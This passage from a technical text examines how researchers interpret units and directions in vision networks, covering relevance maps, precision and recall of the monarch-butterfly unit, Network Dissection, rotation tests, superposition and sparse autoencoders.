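The occluder also adds edges or texture to the image. The 3×3 edge filter from earlier gives 0 on an even patch of brightness 0.8. If a grey square of brightness 0.5 covers the patch's left column, the output rises to 3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.9 because the filter responds to the square's edge. A randomized occluder doesn't add the same edges every time, and averaging over images removes some of the effect, but it still adds texture that wasn't in the photograph.

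### Marking the region in retrieved images

Newer methods try to combine retrieval with a map of the responsible region, so that the viewer sees only the part that matters. *Concept Relevance Propagation*, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, introduced, passes a score called relevance backwards from the network's output. Each unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

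$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the unit's total $z_j$. If one input contributes 4 to a total of 6, it gets two thirds of the unit's relevance. To get a map for one filter, the method sets the relevance of all other filters in its layer to zero and continues down to the pixels. The display then hides the parts of each retrieved image that have little relevance.

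Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a filter in the 16-layer VGG network whose top images show animals on branches. For a photograph of a bee-eater, a brightly coloured bird, they traced the filter's relevance to filters in the two layers below. Some of these responded to horizontal wood and knobbly brown surfaces, others to colourful feathers and threads. At least for this image, both the bird and the branch contributed to the filter's response.

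The calculation accounts for the whole response, but a nonlinear function can reasonably be divided up in more than one way. Adebayo and colleagues note that, in rectifier networks without biases, one basic version of relevance propagation gives the same result as multiplying the gradient by the image. In their tests, a bird remained visible in such products after they had randomized many layers, because the image itself supplied the outline. Achtibat and colleagues use other combinations of rules, so their maps may not fully share this weakness, but a recognizable outline is not evidence that a map is right. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses the same kind of map to describe networks that analyse DNA sequences, and relies on separate statistical tests for claims about what drives a response.

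In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) used relevance to crop images automatically, leaving out anything with less than 1% of the highest relevance in the image. This cautious threshold removes irrelevant surroundings but can keep both the bird and the branch. They had no version of the relevance method for vision transformers, so they used enlarged maps of where the unit was active instead.

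Such maps can highlight the wrong place. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a "despair" feature from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The feature was most active on an empty part of the floor, but tracing it back showed that it depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. *NeuronEye*, which masks the regions where a feature is inactive, would have kept the floor and hidden the pills and the face.

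Han and colleagues tested their maps by insertion, the reverse of occlusion. They started with a blank image and added square patches of the original, beginning with the most important. Patches ranked by the backward trace restored the feature's activation faster than patches ranked by where the feature was active. Insertion can also detect the redundant eyes in the earlier example, because adding either eye restores the full activation. Its weakness is that a mostly blank image is even less like a photograph than one with a small patch covered.

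They also looked through the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Features that were active away from their cause were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14% in layer 22.

### Which property of the region matters

Even a perfect map shows only which pixels cause the response. If it marks a bird's tail, the unit may be responding to the tail's colour, texture or shape, which all occupy the same pixels.

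Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) address this in *From Activation to Intervention* by changing a feature's activation inside a vision transformer and using a separate decoder network to turn the result back into an image. The top images for one feature showed pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to flight. Raising its activation turned the tail white, suggesting that the feature responds to colour.

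To measure whether such edits help, they gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked it which of two similar photographs activated the feature more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for features of DINOv3, a vision transformer, on photographs of birds and on ImageNet.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
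|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Top images with active regions marked | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Top images and edits | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of images | 74.8% | 76.2% |

The edits helped slightly on birds and hurt slightly on ImageNet. Ordinary photographs with low activations helped more in both cases and are much easier to get. A photograph of a similar bird that doesn't activate the feature rules out everything the two birds share as the cause of the response.

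The edits are also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited images back through the transformer, the feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The decoder was trained on real images, so it may also add things that usually go with the intended change. For example, if birds usually sat on branches in those images, strengthening a bird feature could also add a branch.

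## What the strongest patches leave out

Covering or editing part of a patch can show what causes a unit's strongest responses, but most of its responses are weaker and may have a different cause. The top patches show the unit's *preferred stimulus*, which is the input that activates it most within a stated set of inputs. A unit's *selectivity* is how far it responds to one kind of input and not to others, over all inputs. The top patches are evidence of selectivity only if the third premise holds, that the strongest responses are like the weaker ones.

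Precision and recall measure how well a unit's activation picks out a category, such as lamps. *Precision* is the share of inputs above a chosen activation threshold that are lamps, and *recall* is the share of all lamps that are above it. If the top nine patches all show lamps, precision is 100% at a threshold just below the ninth patch's activation. But if the dataset contains 1,000 lamps, recall at that threshold is only 0.9%. The nine patches don't show whether the other 991 lamps activate the unit almost as much or not at all.

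### Crowd workers and the top 60 images

Zhou and colleagues used crowd workers to measure precision. For each unit, they showed a worker the 60 images that activated it most, masked as described earlier. The worker named the common theme, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. Each set also contained three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could submit their answers only if they marked these as misfits.

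In each layer, around 60% of the units had a precision above 75%, so more than 45 of their 60 images fitted the theme. Among these units, simple elements and colours were more common in early layers, and objects and scenes in later ones. The network trained on places had more object detectors than the one trained on ImageNet, although its training labels named only scenes. In its pool5 layer, 15 units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps. Each lamp unit responded most strongly to a different type of lamp. Of the layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

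These precision figures are somewhat inflated because workers chose the theme after seeing the images, and a broad theme such as "horizontal lines" fits many sets of 60 images. The figures also don't measure recall. For a lamp unit, for example, workers never saw the lamps that failed to reach its top 60.

Zhou and colleagues tested some pool5 units further on 8,220 photographs with every object outlined, plotting precision against recall as the threshold changed. They describe the performance of many units as very high. This is better evidence of selectivity than the 60 images, but it covers only objects that the units had already appeared to detect.

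### The monarch butterfly unit

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, calculated both precision and recall on a much larger set of images. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly. They analysed 233 of the 256 conv5 filters and several thousand units in the first two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7.

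Unit 1199 in AlexNet's fc6 layer looks like a detector of monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But the dataset contains 1,241 monarchs, so recall at that threshold is only 0.05. The monarchs' activations range from the unit's maximum of 95 down to exactly zero for 72 of them. AlexNet still classified those 72 correctly, so it can recognize a monarch without this unit.

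We could lower the threshold to include more butterflies, but this also lets in other images. Let $r$ be the recall and $f$ the *false-positive rate*, the share of non-butterflies above the threshold. If butterflies make up a share $\pi$ of the images, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Here $\pi$ is 1,241 out of 721,536, or 0.17%. There are about 580 other images for every butterfly, so even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false positives than there are butterflies. The table assumes, generously, that all 1,241 butterflies lie above the threshold.

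| False-positive rate | Other images above the threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 72 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 720 | 63% |
| 1% | 7,203 | 15% |
| 8% | 57,624 | 2% |

The last row is close to the unit's behaviour at the lower threshold that Gale and colleagues examined. They chose the threshold with the highest *informedness*, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, and the unit scored 0.82. For example, a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.08 would give that score and put about 1,117 butterflies and some 57,600 other images above the threshold. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold are not butterflies. Their informedness score implies at most 98.7%, because 72 butterflies have zero activation, but butterflies are a small minority by either figure.

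Precision depends on the mix of images as well as on the unit. With equal numbers of butterflies and other images, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 92%. Informedness weights the two groups equally regardless of size, so maximising it leads to a low threshold when the category is rare. Someone who wanted a useful butterfly detector for this dataset would choose a higher threshold.

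No unit in the study separated a class cleanly. For each unit, Gale and colleagues measured the proportion of images in one class that had higher activations than every image in all other classes. The highest proportion for any unit, including the conv5 filters they tested, was 8% of the monarch images, for a unit in fc7.

They also show how comparing averages can mislead. One common measure is $(\mu_A-\mu_B)/(\mu_A+\mu_B)$, where $\mu_A$ is the mean activation for a class and $\mu_B$ is the mean for all other images. Unit 1199 scores 0.92 for monarchs, out of a maximum of 1. Monarch images average about 39, so the other images must average about 1.6. That average is low because 596,734 images give zero, even though thousands of other non-monarch images activate the unit strongly.

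### Are class labels a fair test?

ImageNet's labels name whole objects, while a hidden unit may detect a part, colour or texture that many objects share. A perfect wheel detector would have low precision for "school bus", because cars and bicycles also have wheels, and it would miss many buses photographed from the front. The unit that responds to both dog faces and arrays of dots would likewise do badly on either label. Unit 1199's "false positives" could therefore be correct detections of something ImageNet doesn't label.

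Gale and colleagues accept part of this objection. They conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in monarchs than in other classes. If the false-positive rate is near 8%, whatever activates the unit above the lower threshold must be more common than a butterfly's wing pattern, perhaps orange patches or dark lines on a bright background. The preferred stimulus would then need a different description from the features that cause weaker responses.

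Gale and colleagues also concede that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is partly a matter of definition. One standard they consider reasonable is a threshold at which the unit has more hits than either misses or false alarms. Unit 1199 fails this standard at both thresholds described above, with too many misses at one and too many false alarms at the other. The fair test would be a threshold between the two. Low selectivity also doesn't make a unit useless. They cite an experiment in which removing the most selective units tended to harm recognition of the matching category more than that of other categories.

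### Network Dissection

We can avoid relying on class labels by using images in which people have outlined many kinds of things, including parts and textures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced the NetDissect method that Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested with two datasets. Its image collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, the method works as follows:

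1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image.
2. Set the threshold so that only 0.5% of these activations exceed it.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image and mark the area above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the total area that is both marked and labelled by the total combined area. This is the *intersection over union*, or IoU.
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

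The denominator includes every labelled area that the unit missed, so the IoU depends on recall as well as precision. If $P$ and $R$ are the precision and recall of the marked area, counted in pixels, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{1}{\frac1P+\frac1R-1}$$

The 0.04 cut-off is lenient. A unit passes if half of its marked area shows lamps and it marks just over 4% of the total lamp area. It also passes if both shares are 7.7%. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is better suited to comparing networks than to deciding whether one unit is a detector.

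The threshold also limits the score for concepts that cover a large area. The marked pixels make up about 0.5% of the total image area, so a concept that fills more than an eighth of that total could hardly reach a score of 0.04, even if every marked pixel lay inside the concept.

Gale and colleagues looked at the units with the highest IoU for "bus" in three networks. On average, images of buses activated these units more than other images did, but fewer than 75% of each unit's top 60 images showed buses, and for one unit none did.

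To check the units' names, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers each unit's 15 most activating patches and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They used only units that people had already agreed on a description for, and tested the human descriptions the same way. The results are for AlexNet trained on places.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units with an agreed human description | 57 of 96 | 126 of 256 | 247 of 384 | 258 of 384 | 194 of 256 |
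| Human descriptions accepted | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
| Network Dissection names accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Network Dissection does best in conv5, although people's own descriptions are still better there. Workers accepted 75% of its names for object units in that layer, but only 39% for texture units. In conv1, Broden's colours and textures adequately describe only a minority of the units. A unit that responds to something Broden has no label for gets a poor score or a misleading name. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives examples of such mismatches, including a unit that the method called "crosswalk" and people called "horizontal lines".

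This validation has the same gap as the earlier crowd study, because the workers saw only top patches. IoU is computed over the whole dataset, so it can capture behavior that the top patches don't show. When Zhou, Bau and their colleagues combined conv5's units at random, the top patches of one combination consistently showed heads, but its IoU for heads was lower than the best single unit's.

### How much the weaker activations matter

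We could ignore weaker activations if they had no effect on the network's output. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested whether they do in a 50-layer ResNet. They set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and error changed on each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then ranked the images by the unit's activation and added up the changes.

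| Images with the highest activation | Share of images | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Top 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 10% |
| Top 5,000 | 10% | 12% | 31% |
| Top 25,000 | 50% | 55% | 77% |

Each of the top 15 images contributes almost nine times as much to a unit's effect as an average image, but there are so few of them that together they account for only 0.26% of it. In the first layer, the effect is spread almost evenly over the images. However, Oikarinen and Weng ranked images by the unit's average activation over all positions. An image with a small object that activates the filter strongly at one position could have a low average, so some of the "weak" images may produce strong local responses.

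Including weaker activations changes the description of some units but not others. In the network's last group of layers, unit 140 responds to birds throughout its activation range, with different kinds of birds at different levels. Unit 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones, so its top patches alone would suggest that it only detects snow.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's activations into five ranges and labelled each range separately. A label could combine up to three concepts, such as "black or blue or grey", and the program chose the label with the highest IoU. They tested the last layer of an 18-layer ResNet.

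In the lowest range, 93% of the 128 units examined had labels made mostly of colours and very general things. An untrained network gave the same kind of label in every range, so the program probably returns these labels when activations carry no particular meaning. The lowest range nevertheless had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the top range, because common colours cover so much of an image that they overlap with almost anything. A high IoU is therefore weak evidence for a label unless we compare it with an untrained network's.

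The middle ranges were more informative. Lower activations often corresponded to general things such as buildings and sky, and higher ones to specific objects. Within an image, the lower activations tended to surround the object that produced the higher ones. For units like these, the top patches show only the centre of the area that activates them. Other units responded to unrelated things at different activation levels, such as one with labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks.

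La Rosa and colleagues counted about 85% of the units as having unrelated labels somewhere in their activation range. An earlier study they cite, which looked only at the highest activations, found them in 31% of units. The 85% is rough because they judged by hand which labels were related. It may also be too high, because a unit counted as consistent only if all five labels were related, and the label for the lowest activations usually meant little.

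The rectifier hides differences between images at the bottom of the range, as it did for the reversed edge and the even patch. Real neurons have no such cut-off at their resting level, so the bottom of their range can be informative. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) uses a computer model of monkey visual neurons to search 1.2 million ImageNet images for the ones that most excite and most suppress each neuron. Many of the neurons are active even at rest, and specific features suppress them. The most activating images would therefore show only half of what such a neuron responds to. A similar search in a convolutional network would have to rank the totals before the rectifier.

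Low-activation images also help with features of vision transformers. When Gu and colleagues repeated their prediction test on photographs of cars, adding such images raised accuracy from 67.4% to 73.2%, a gain similar to the one for birds.

### Automatic text labels

Programs can now label units without a fixed list of concepts outlined in images, but most still start from the top images. MILAN, an early example, is a small network trained to describe a unit's 15 most activating images. CLIP-Dissect uses about 100 and finds the best-matching word or phrase with CLIP. Describe-and-Dissect gives the top images to larger language and image models. MAIA uses a language model as an agent that can also generate new images or edit existing ones to test its guesses.

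Editing an image can show that a label names a real cause. *LINE* (2026), which also uses a language model to label units, removed the volcano from an image that activated a "volcano" unit and the steam train from an image that activated another unit. Both activations fell almost to zero. This supports the second premise, because the object was necessary for the response in those images. The edits don't show whether other volcanoes activate the unit or whether weaker responses have a different cause.

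People usually check such labels by looking at the top images again, which cannot reveal that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds only to pets and a dataset of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table uses the definitions of precision and recall given above. The paper swaps the two names because it treats the label as a prediction of the activation.

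| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the three active images would find "animal" as good a label as "pet", since both have a precision of 1. They would see that "animal" is too broad only if they also saw the bear, monkey and flamingo, which are animals but don't activate the unit.

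Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into a general test. They took a correct label, applied it to more random images until it covered twice as many, and checked whether the score fell. Precision did not fall for any unit, because extra labels cannot reduce the share of active images that have the label. A second test removed half of the correct labels. Only five of 18 measures passed both tests, including IoU and the correlation between label and activation. But correlation failed when half of the images were those that activated the unit most and half were random, a common way to save money.

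### Ratings across the whole range

Correlation is expensive to measure with human raters because they must judge every image. Three ratings for each of 50,000 images would cost about $600 per label. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced the cost to $0.72 per label by having two raters judge each of 90 selected images.

A random sample of 90 images would usually contain no examples of a rare concept. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to estimate which images contained the concept. They sampled images more often when this estimate and the unit's activation suggested that those images would affect the correlation most, then gave the frequently sampled images less weight to correct the resulting bias.

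Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a pilot study. At that rate, if a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a single rater would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others, much like the unit in the butterfly example. To reduce the effect of these errors, Oikarinen and colleagues combined the ratings using Bayes' rule, starting from the assumption that most images do not contain the concept.

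They tested five labelling methods on 100 units from each of two networks, a 50-layer ResNet and a vision transformer. The table shows the average correlation between label and activation, calculated from human ratings without using SigLIP's estimates as a starting point.

| Method | Basis for the label | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Top images | 0.150 | 0.123 |
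| INVERT | ImageNet class labels | 0.126 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Top images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | Top images and experiments | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | All activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |

All the correlations are low. Even 0.178 means the label accounts for only about 3% of the variation in a unit's activation. Rating errors lower the scores, and a yes-or-no label can't match a graded activation exactly. These limits apply to every method, so they don't explain why Linear Explanations, the method of Oikarinen and Weng, does best in both networks. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its lead to choosing labels that fit the whole range of activations. They suggest that labels based on top images are often too specific to cover weaker activations.

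Allowing several concepts per unit helps more than improving a single label. In an automatic version of the test on the same ResNet layer, with SigLIP in place of human raters, Linear Explanations scored 0.24 with one concept and 0.38 with an average of about five. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced a unit's activations with those predicted from its label and measured how well this preserved the network's output. A constant average activation scores 0 on this measure, and a perfect prediction scores 1. Labels with several concepts scored only 0.07, compared with 0.02 for CLIP-Dissect's labels and 0.01 for MILAN's.

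## Single filters or combinations of filters

Even labels with several concepts predict a unit's activations poorly. One possible reason is that the unit is the wrong thing to label, because the network spreads what it has learned over several units. Patch retrieval works equally well for a *direction*, a weighted combination of a layer's units. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for an image $x$, the score of that image for a direction $v$ is

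$$v\cdot\phi(x)=\sum_i v_i\,\phi_i(x)$$

A single unit is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The fourth premise is that these single-unit directions are the right ones to describe.

### Top images for random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) challenged this premise in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They ranked images from outside the training set by the activations of single units, and then by random directions in the space of activations. In a network that recognized handwritten digits from MNIST, the top images for one unit were nearly all 2s, which the researchers describe as sharing a diagonal stroke. The top images for one random direction were also 2s, which they describe as sharing a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top ImageNet photographs seemed to belong together whether they were ranked by a unit or by a random direction.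 Szegedy and colleagues conclude that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units.

They made this comparison by eye on a few examples, without a quantitative measure or independent raters. Top images that have something in common are also weak evidence that a direction means something. Similar images produce similar activations in every unit, so they get similar scores for any direction. Suppose the images of each digit $d$ cluster tightly around an average activation vector $m_d$. Every image of that digit then scores about $v\cdot m_d$, so the top images all show the digit with the highest value, even if $v$ is a meaningless direction.

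### Why units might be special

In a network without rectifiers, units would have no special status. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of a network with two layers of weights, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and nothing between them. For any rotation $Q$,

$$W_2W_1=(W_2Q^{\top})(QW_1)$$

so we can replace the units by any rotated set of directions and the network computes the same output. A single unit in such a network could stand for anything.

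A rectifier changes this because it acts on each unit separately. If two units have totals of 1 and −1, the rectifier turns them into 1 and 0. If we instead turn the axes by 45 degrees, apply the rectifier there and turn them back, we get 1 and −1. The result depends on the axes, so training can favor some arrangements of features over others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the units of such a layer a *privileged basis*, but notes that features often still don't line up with the units. We need experiments to find out whether they do in a real network.

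### Rotating a layer of AlexNet

Zhou, Bau and colleagues tested the claim about random directions with Network Dissection, which scores a unit by how well its most active areas overlap with labelled concepts. If any direction is as good as a unit, replacing all of a layer's units with random directions should leave the number of matched concepts about the same. They took the 256 conv5 units of AlexNet trained on places and applied a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position. The rotation gives 256 new directions at right angles to one another and loses no information, because the opposite rotation restores the original activations.

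The rotated layer matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations had smaller effects, which grew with the size of the rotation. The researchers repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other copies of AlexNet, one trained on ImageNet and one on a different set of places, and the number of distinct concepts fell in both.

The size of the drop makes sense because a rotation mixes the units thoroughly. Each direction's squared weights on the 256 units add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/16. For any particular unit, the largest weight among the 256 directions is expected to be only about 0.18. So if one unit detects lamps by itself, no direction in the rotated layer consists mostly of that unit.

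The rotated layer was still nearly as useful for recognizing places. Zhou, Bau and colleagues froze an AlexNet up to pool5 and retrained its fully connected layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original pool5 activations and 51.7% with rotated ones, compared with 50.3% before retraining. A network can therefore be accurate without units that match concepts, so we cannot infer from its accuracy that its units are the right things to describe.

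### How both results can be right

Some of the random directions had convincing top patches, as Szegedy and colleagues would expect. One was the combination mentioned earlier. Its top patches consistently showed heads, even though its IoU was lower than the best single unit's.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose heads occupy 1% of the positions in a dataset. A head unit's activation is 30 for the clearest tenth of them, about 5 for the other heads, and 0 elsewhere. A random direction gives this unit a weight of 0.2, and the other 255 units add random variation with a standard deviation of 1. Clear heads then score about 6, other heads about 1, and everything else about 0. Network Dissection marks the top 0.5% of positions.

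| | Head unit | Random direction |
|---|---|---|
| Heads among the top 15 patches | 15 | 15 |
| Precision in the marked area | 100% | 28% |
| Recall | 50% | 14% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Both rows of patches would look perfect. The clearest heads stand out from the variation that the other units add, but the fainter ones do not. Most of the marked area contains something else, so the third premise fails for the random direction.

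### Limits of the rotation test

The count covers only concepts labelled in Broden, so it omits any direction that responds to something else. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes this objection and adds that matching a labelled concept is not the same as being interpretable.

The result also depends on training. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues added batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations during training, the units matched clearly fewer concepts, although accuracy rose slightly. They suggest the rescaling lets a network rotate its axes more easily as it learns.

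*Soft Matching Distance* (2023) tests, without labels, whether the choice of axes is arbitrary. If it were, two networks trained from different random starting weights would have unrelated units, and rotating the axes of one network would not make its units match the other's any worse. The study rotated the axes by increasing amounts in networks trained on small photographs. The units of separately trained networks matched better than chance, in early and late convolutional layers and across two architectures. This supports the idea that units are special, but does not show that people can interpret them.

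Both tests compare units with random directions. Units could win that comparison easily and still be worse than directions chosen with more care.

### More features than units

Several units described earlier respond to unrelated things, such as the pool5 unit activated by both dog faces and arrays of dots. The usual explanation for such *polysemantic units* is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has units by storing them as overlapping directions.

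A layer of four units can store six features if each feature activates a different pair of units. The last column shows the output of a direction that adds units 1 and 2, after a bias of −1 and a rectifier are applied.

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Units 1 and 2 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dots | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keyboard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
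| Text | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The top patches for unit 1 would be a mixture of dog faces, dots and keyboards. If the dataset had few keyboards, a viewer might not notice that the unit responds to them. The combined direction responds only to dog faces, so a viewer would interpret its top patches easily and correctly.

The arrangement fails when features occur together. An image with both dots and grass activates all four units, so the combined direction responds as if there were a dog. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together, as is the case for most objects in photographs.

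In this layer, the useful directions to describe combine particular pairs of units, unlike single units or random directions. These pairs are hard to find without knowing the features in advance.

### Directions from clusters of images

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) looked for such directions by applying K-means to the activations of an early layer with 256 units, in a 50-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. K-means groups images with similar activations, and the centre of each group serves as a direction.

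A direction's score is the average similarity between every pair of its five top images. Similarity is measured with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in another trained network. LPIPS was checked against an earlier experiment in which people chose which of two images would activate a unit more. Choices made with LPIPS agreed with people's fairly well for early layers, with a score of up to 0.71, where chance is 0.5. The agreement was weaker in later layers, so the main analysis covers only an early one.

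The K-means directions had more similar top images than the single units did. They averaged −0.0159, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better, compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. Using 128 or 512 directions instead of 256 made no difference. It was also easier for a program to predict which of two images activated a K-means direction more strongly, including for images with moderate activations. This advantage was largest when the program compared only average colours and smallest when it compared category labels. Much of the gain in this layer may therefore come from more consistent colour.

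Klindt and colleagues also added up pairs of units and calculated the *synergy* of units $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{synergy}(a,b)=I(a+b)-\max\big(I(a),\,I(b)\big)$$

where $I$ is the similarity score. Units 1 and 2 in the four-unit example would have positive synergy, because their sum gives only dog faces. In the ResNet, most pairs had negative synergy, but a good fraction had positive synergy. Units that already had similar top images gained the least from a partner. This pattern fits a layer in which some units are fine to describe alone and others are not.

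But K-means has a built-in advantage in this comparison because it groups images with similar activations. The top images for a group's centre will therefore tend to look alike, for the same reason that a random direction can produce a row of 2s. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between K-means directions and units in untrained networks, so at least part of the advantage doesn't come from features the network learned.

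### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, described earlier, are now the most common way to look for directions. The simplest version calculates the feature activations $z$ and the rebuilt layer activations $\hat\phi$ as

$$z=\max\big(0,\;W(\phi-b)+c\big),\qquad \hat\phi=Dz+b$$

Training adjusts the weights $W$ and $D$ and the biases $b$ and $c$ to make the rebuilt activations $\hat\phi$ close to $\phi$ while keeping most of $z$ at or near zero. Each column of $D$ is a direction in the layer. An ideal autoencoder for the four-unit layer would have six features, one for each pair of units, and would compute the dog feature as shown in the table's last column.

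Researchers then interpret each feature by looking at its top images or patches, so the premises about coverage, cause and representativeness apply to these features as much as to single units.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs, for 27 combinations. For their main measure, a program describes in words each square of a 4×4 grid over an image. A language model reads the descriptions and activations for five of a feature's top images and guesses what the feature responds to. It then uses that guess to predict the feature's activation in each square of ten other images, five with high activations and five chosen at random. The prediction score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

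The table averages the nine combinations for each kind of autoencoder. The similarity score measures how alike the images that activate a feature are.

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Variation rebuilt | Prediction score | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 96% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 94% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

All three reconstruct the activations well, but accurate reconstruction evidently does not make the features easy to interpret. The two measures of interpretability also give conflicting results, with the matching-pursuit autoencoder scoring best on prediction and worst on similarity. Across all 27 combinations, Chiaburu and colleagues found no strong correlation between either of these measures and any other.

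These results are only moderately strong evidence against sparse autoencoders. The vanilla version has half of its features active at once, so it is hardly sparse and does not test the idea that a few features explain each patch. The prediction score also depends on the written descriptions, which leave out much of what is in an image. Randomly shuffling the descriptions lowered one score from 0.35 to about zero, so they carry some information, but a low score could still come from a poor description of a clear feature. In a survey of 16 people about two features, the score correlated positively with human performance, but the estimate was imprecise (0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87). All 27 combinations are autoencoders, so the scores cannot be used to judge whether the transformers' own units would have done better or worse.

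### Units that recur in different networks

Single units may be the right choice for some features but not others. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* gives evidence for this from vision transformers with 80 million to 5 billion parameters. It studies units in the transformers' internal layers, not convolutional filters. Each unit has its own weights and nonlinearity.

The study ran its generated images through pairs of separately trained models and correlated the activations of every unit in one with every unit in the other. It counted two units as shared if each was the other's best match. The number of shared units grew as a power of the total number, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with 15 times as many units would have about five times as many shared ones, so the proportion of shared units would be about a third as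 large. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

A language model, GPT-5.4, judged each unit's top images. As models grew, it found a single visual feature more often in shared units and less often in the others.

The researchers explain both trends with a simple model of superposition. They assume that a network has a limited capacity for keeping features separate, and that the $r$-th most useful feature has value $r^{-\beta}$. The network does best by giving the most useful features their own units and packing the rest together. Only the single-feature units match across networks, because they look much the same in each one while mixtures vary. In the model, the number of matching units grows as $N^{1/\beta}$ for $N$ units, and the observed exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2.

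The theory fits the counts well, but the evidence about what the units respond to comes only from top images. A unit such as the one that responds to snow at high activations and dogs at lower ones could therefore appear to have a single meaning. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the five activating images out of ten, it classified 79% of the images correctly. This test was fairly easy because the other five images came from the bottom half of the unit's range. The trend also does not hold for DINOv3, whose training puts extra constraints on its internal activations and which showed no steady growth in shared units.

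### Removing selective units

A unit can have clear top patches and still contribute little to the network's answers. *Ablation* tests the unit's contribution directly by setting the unit to zero, as Oikarinen and Weng did, and measuring the loss of accuracy.

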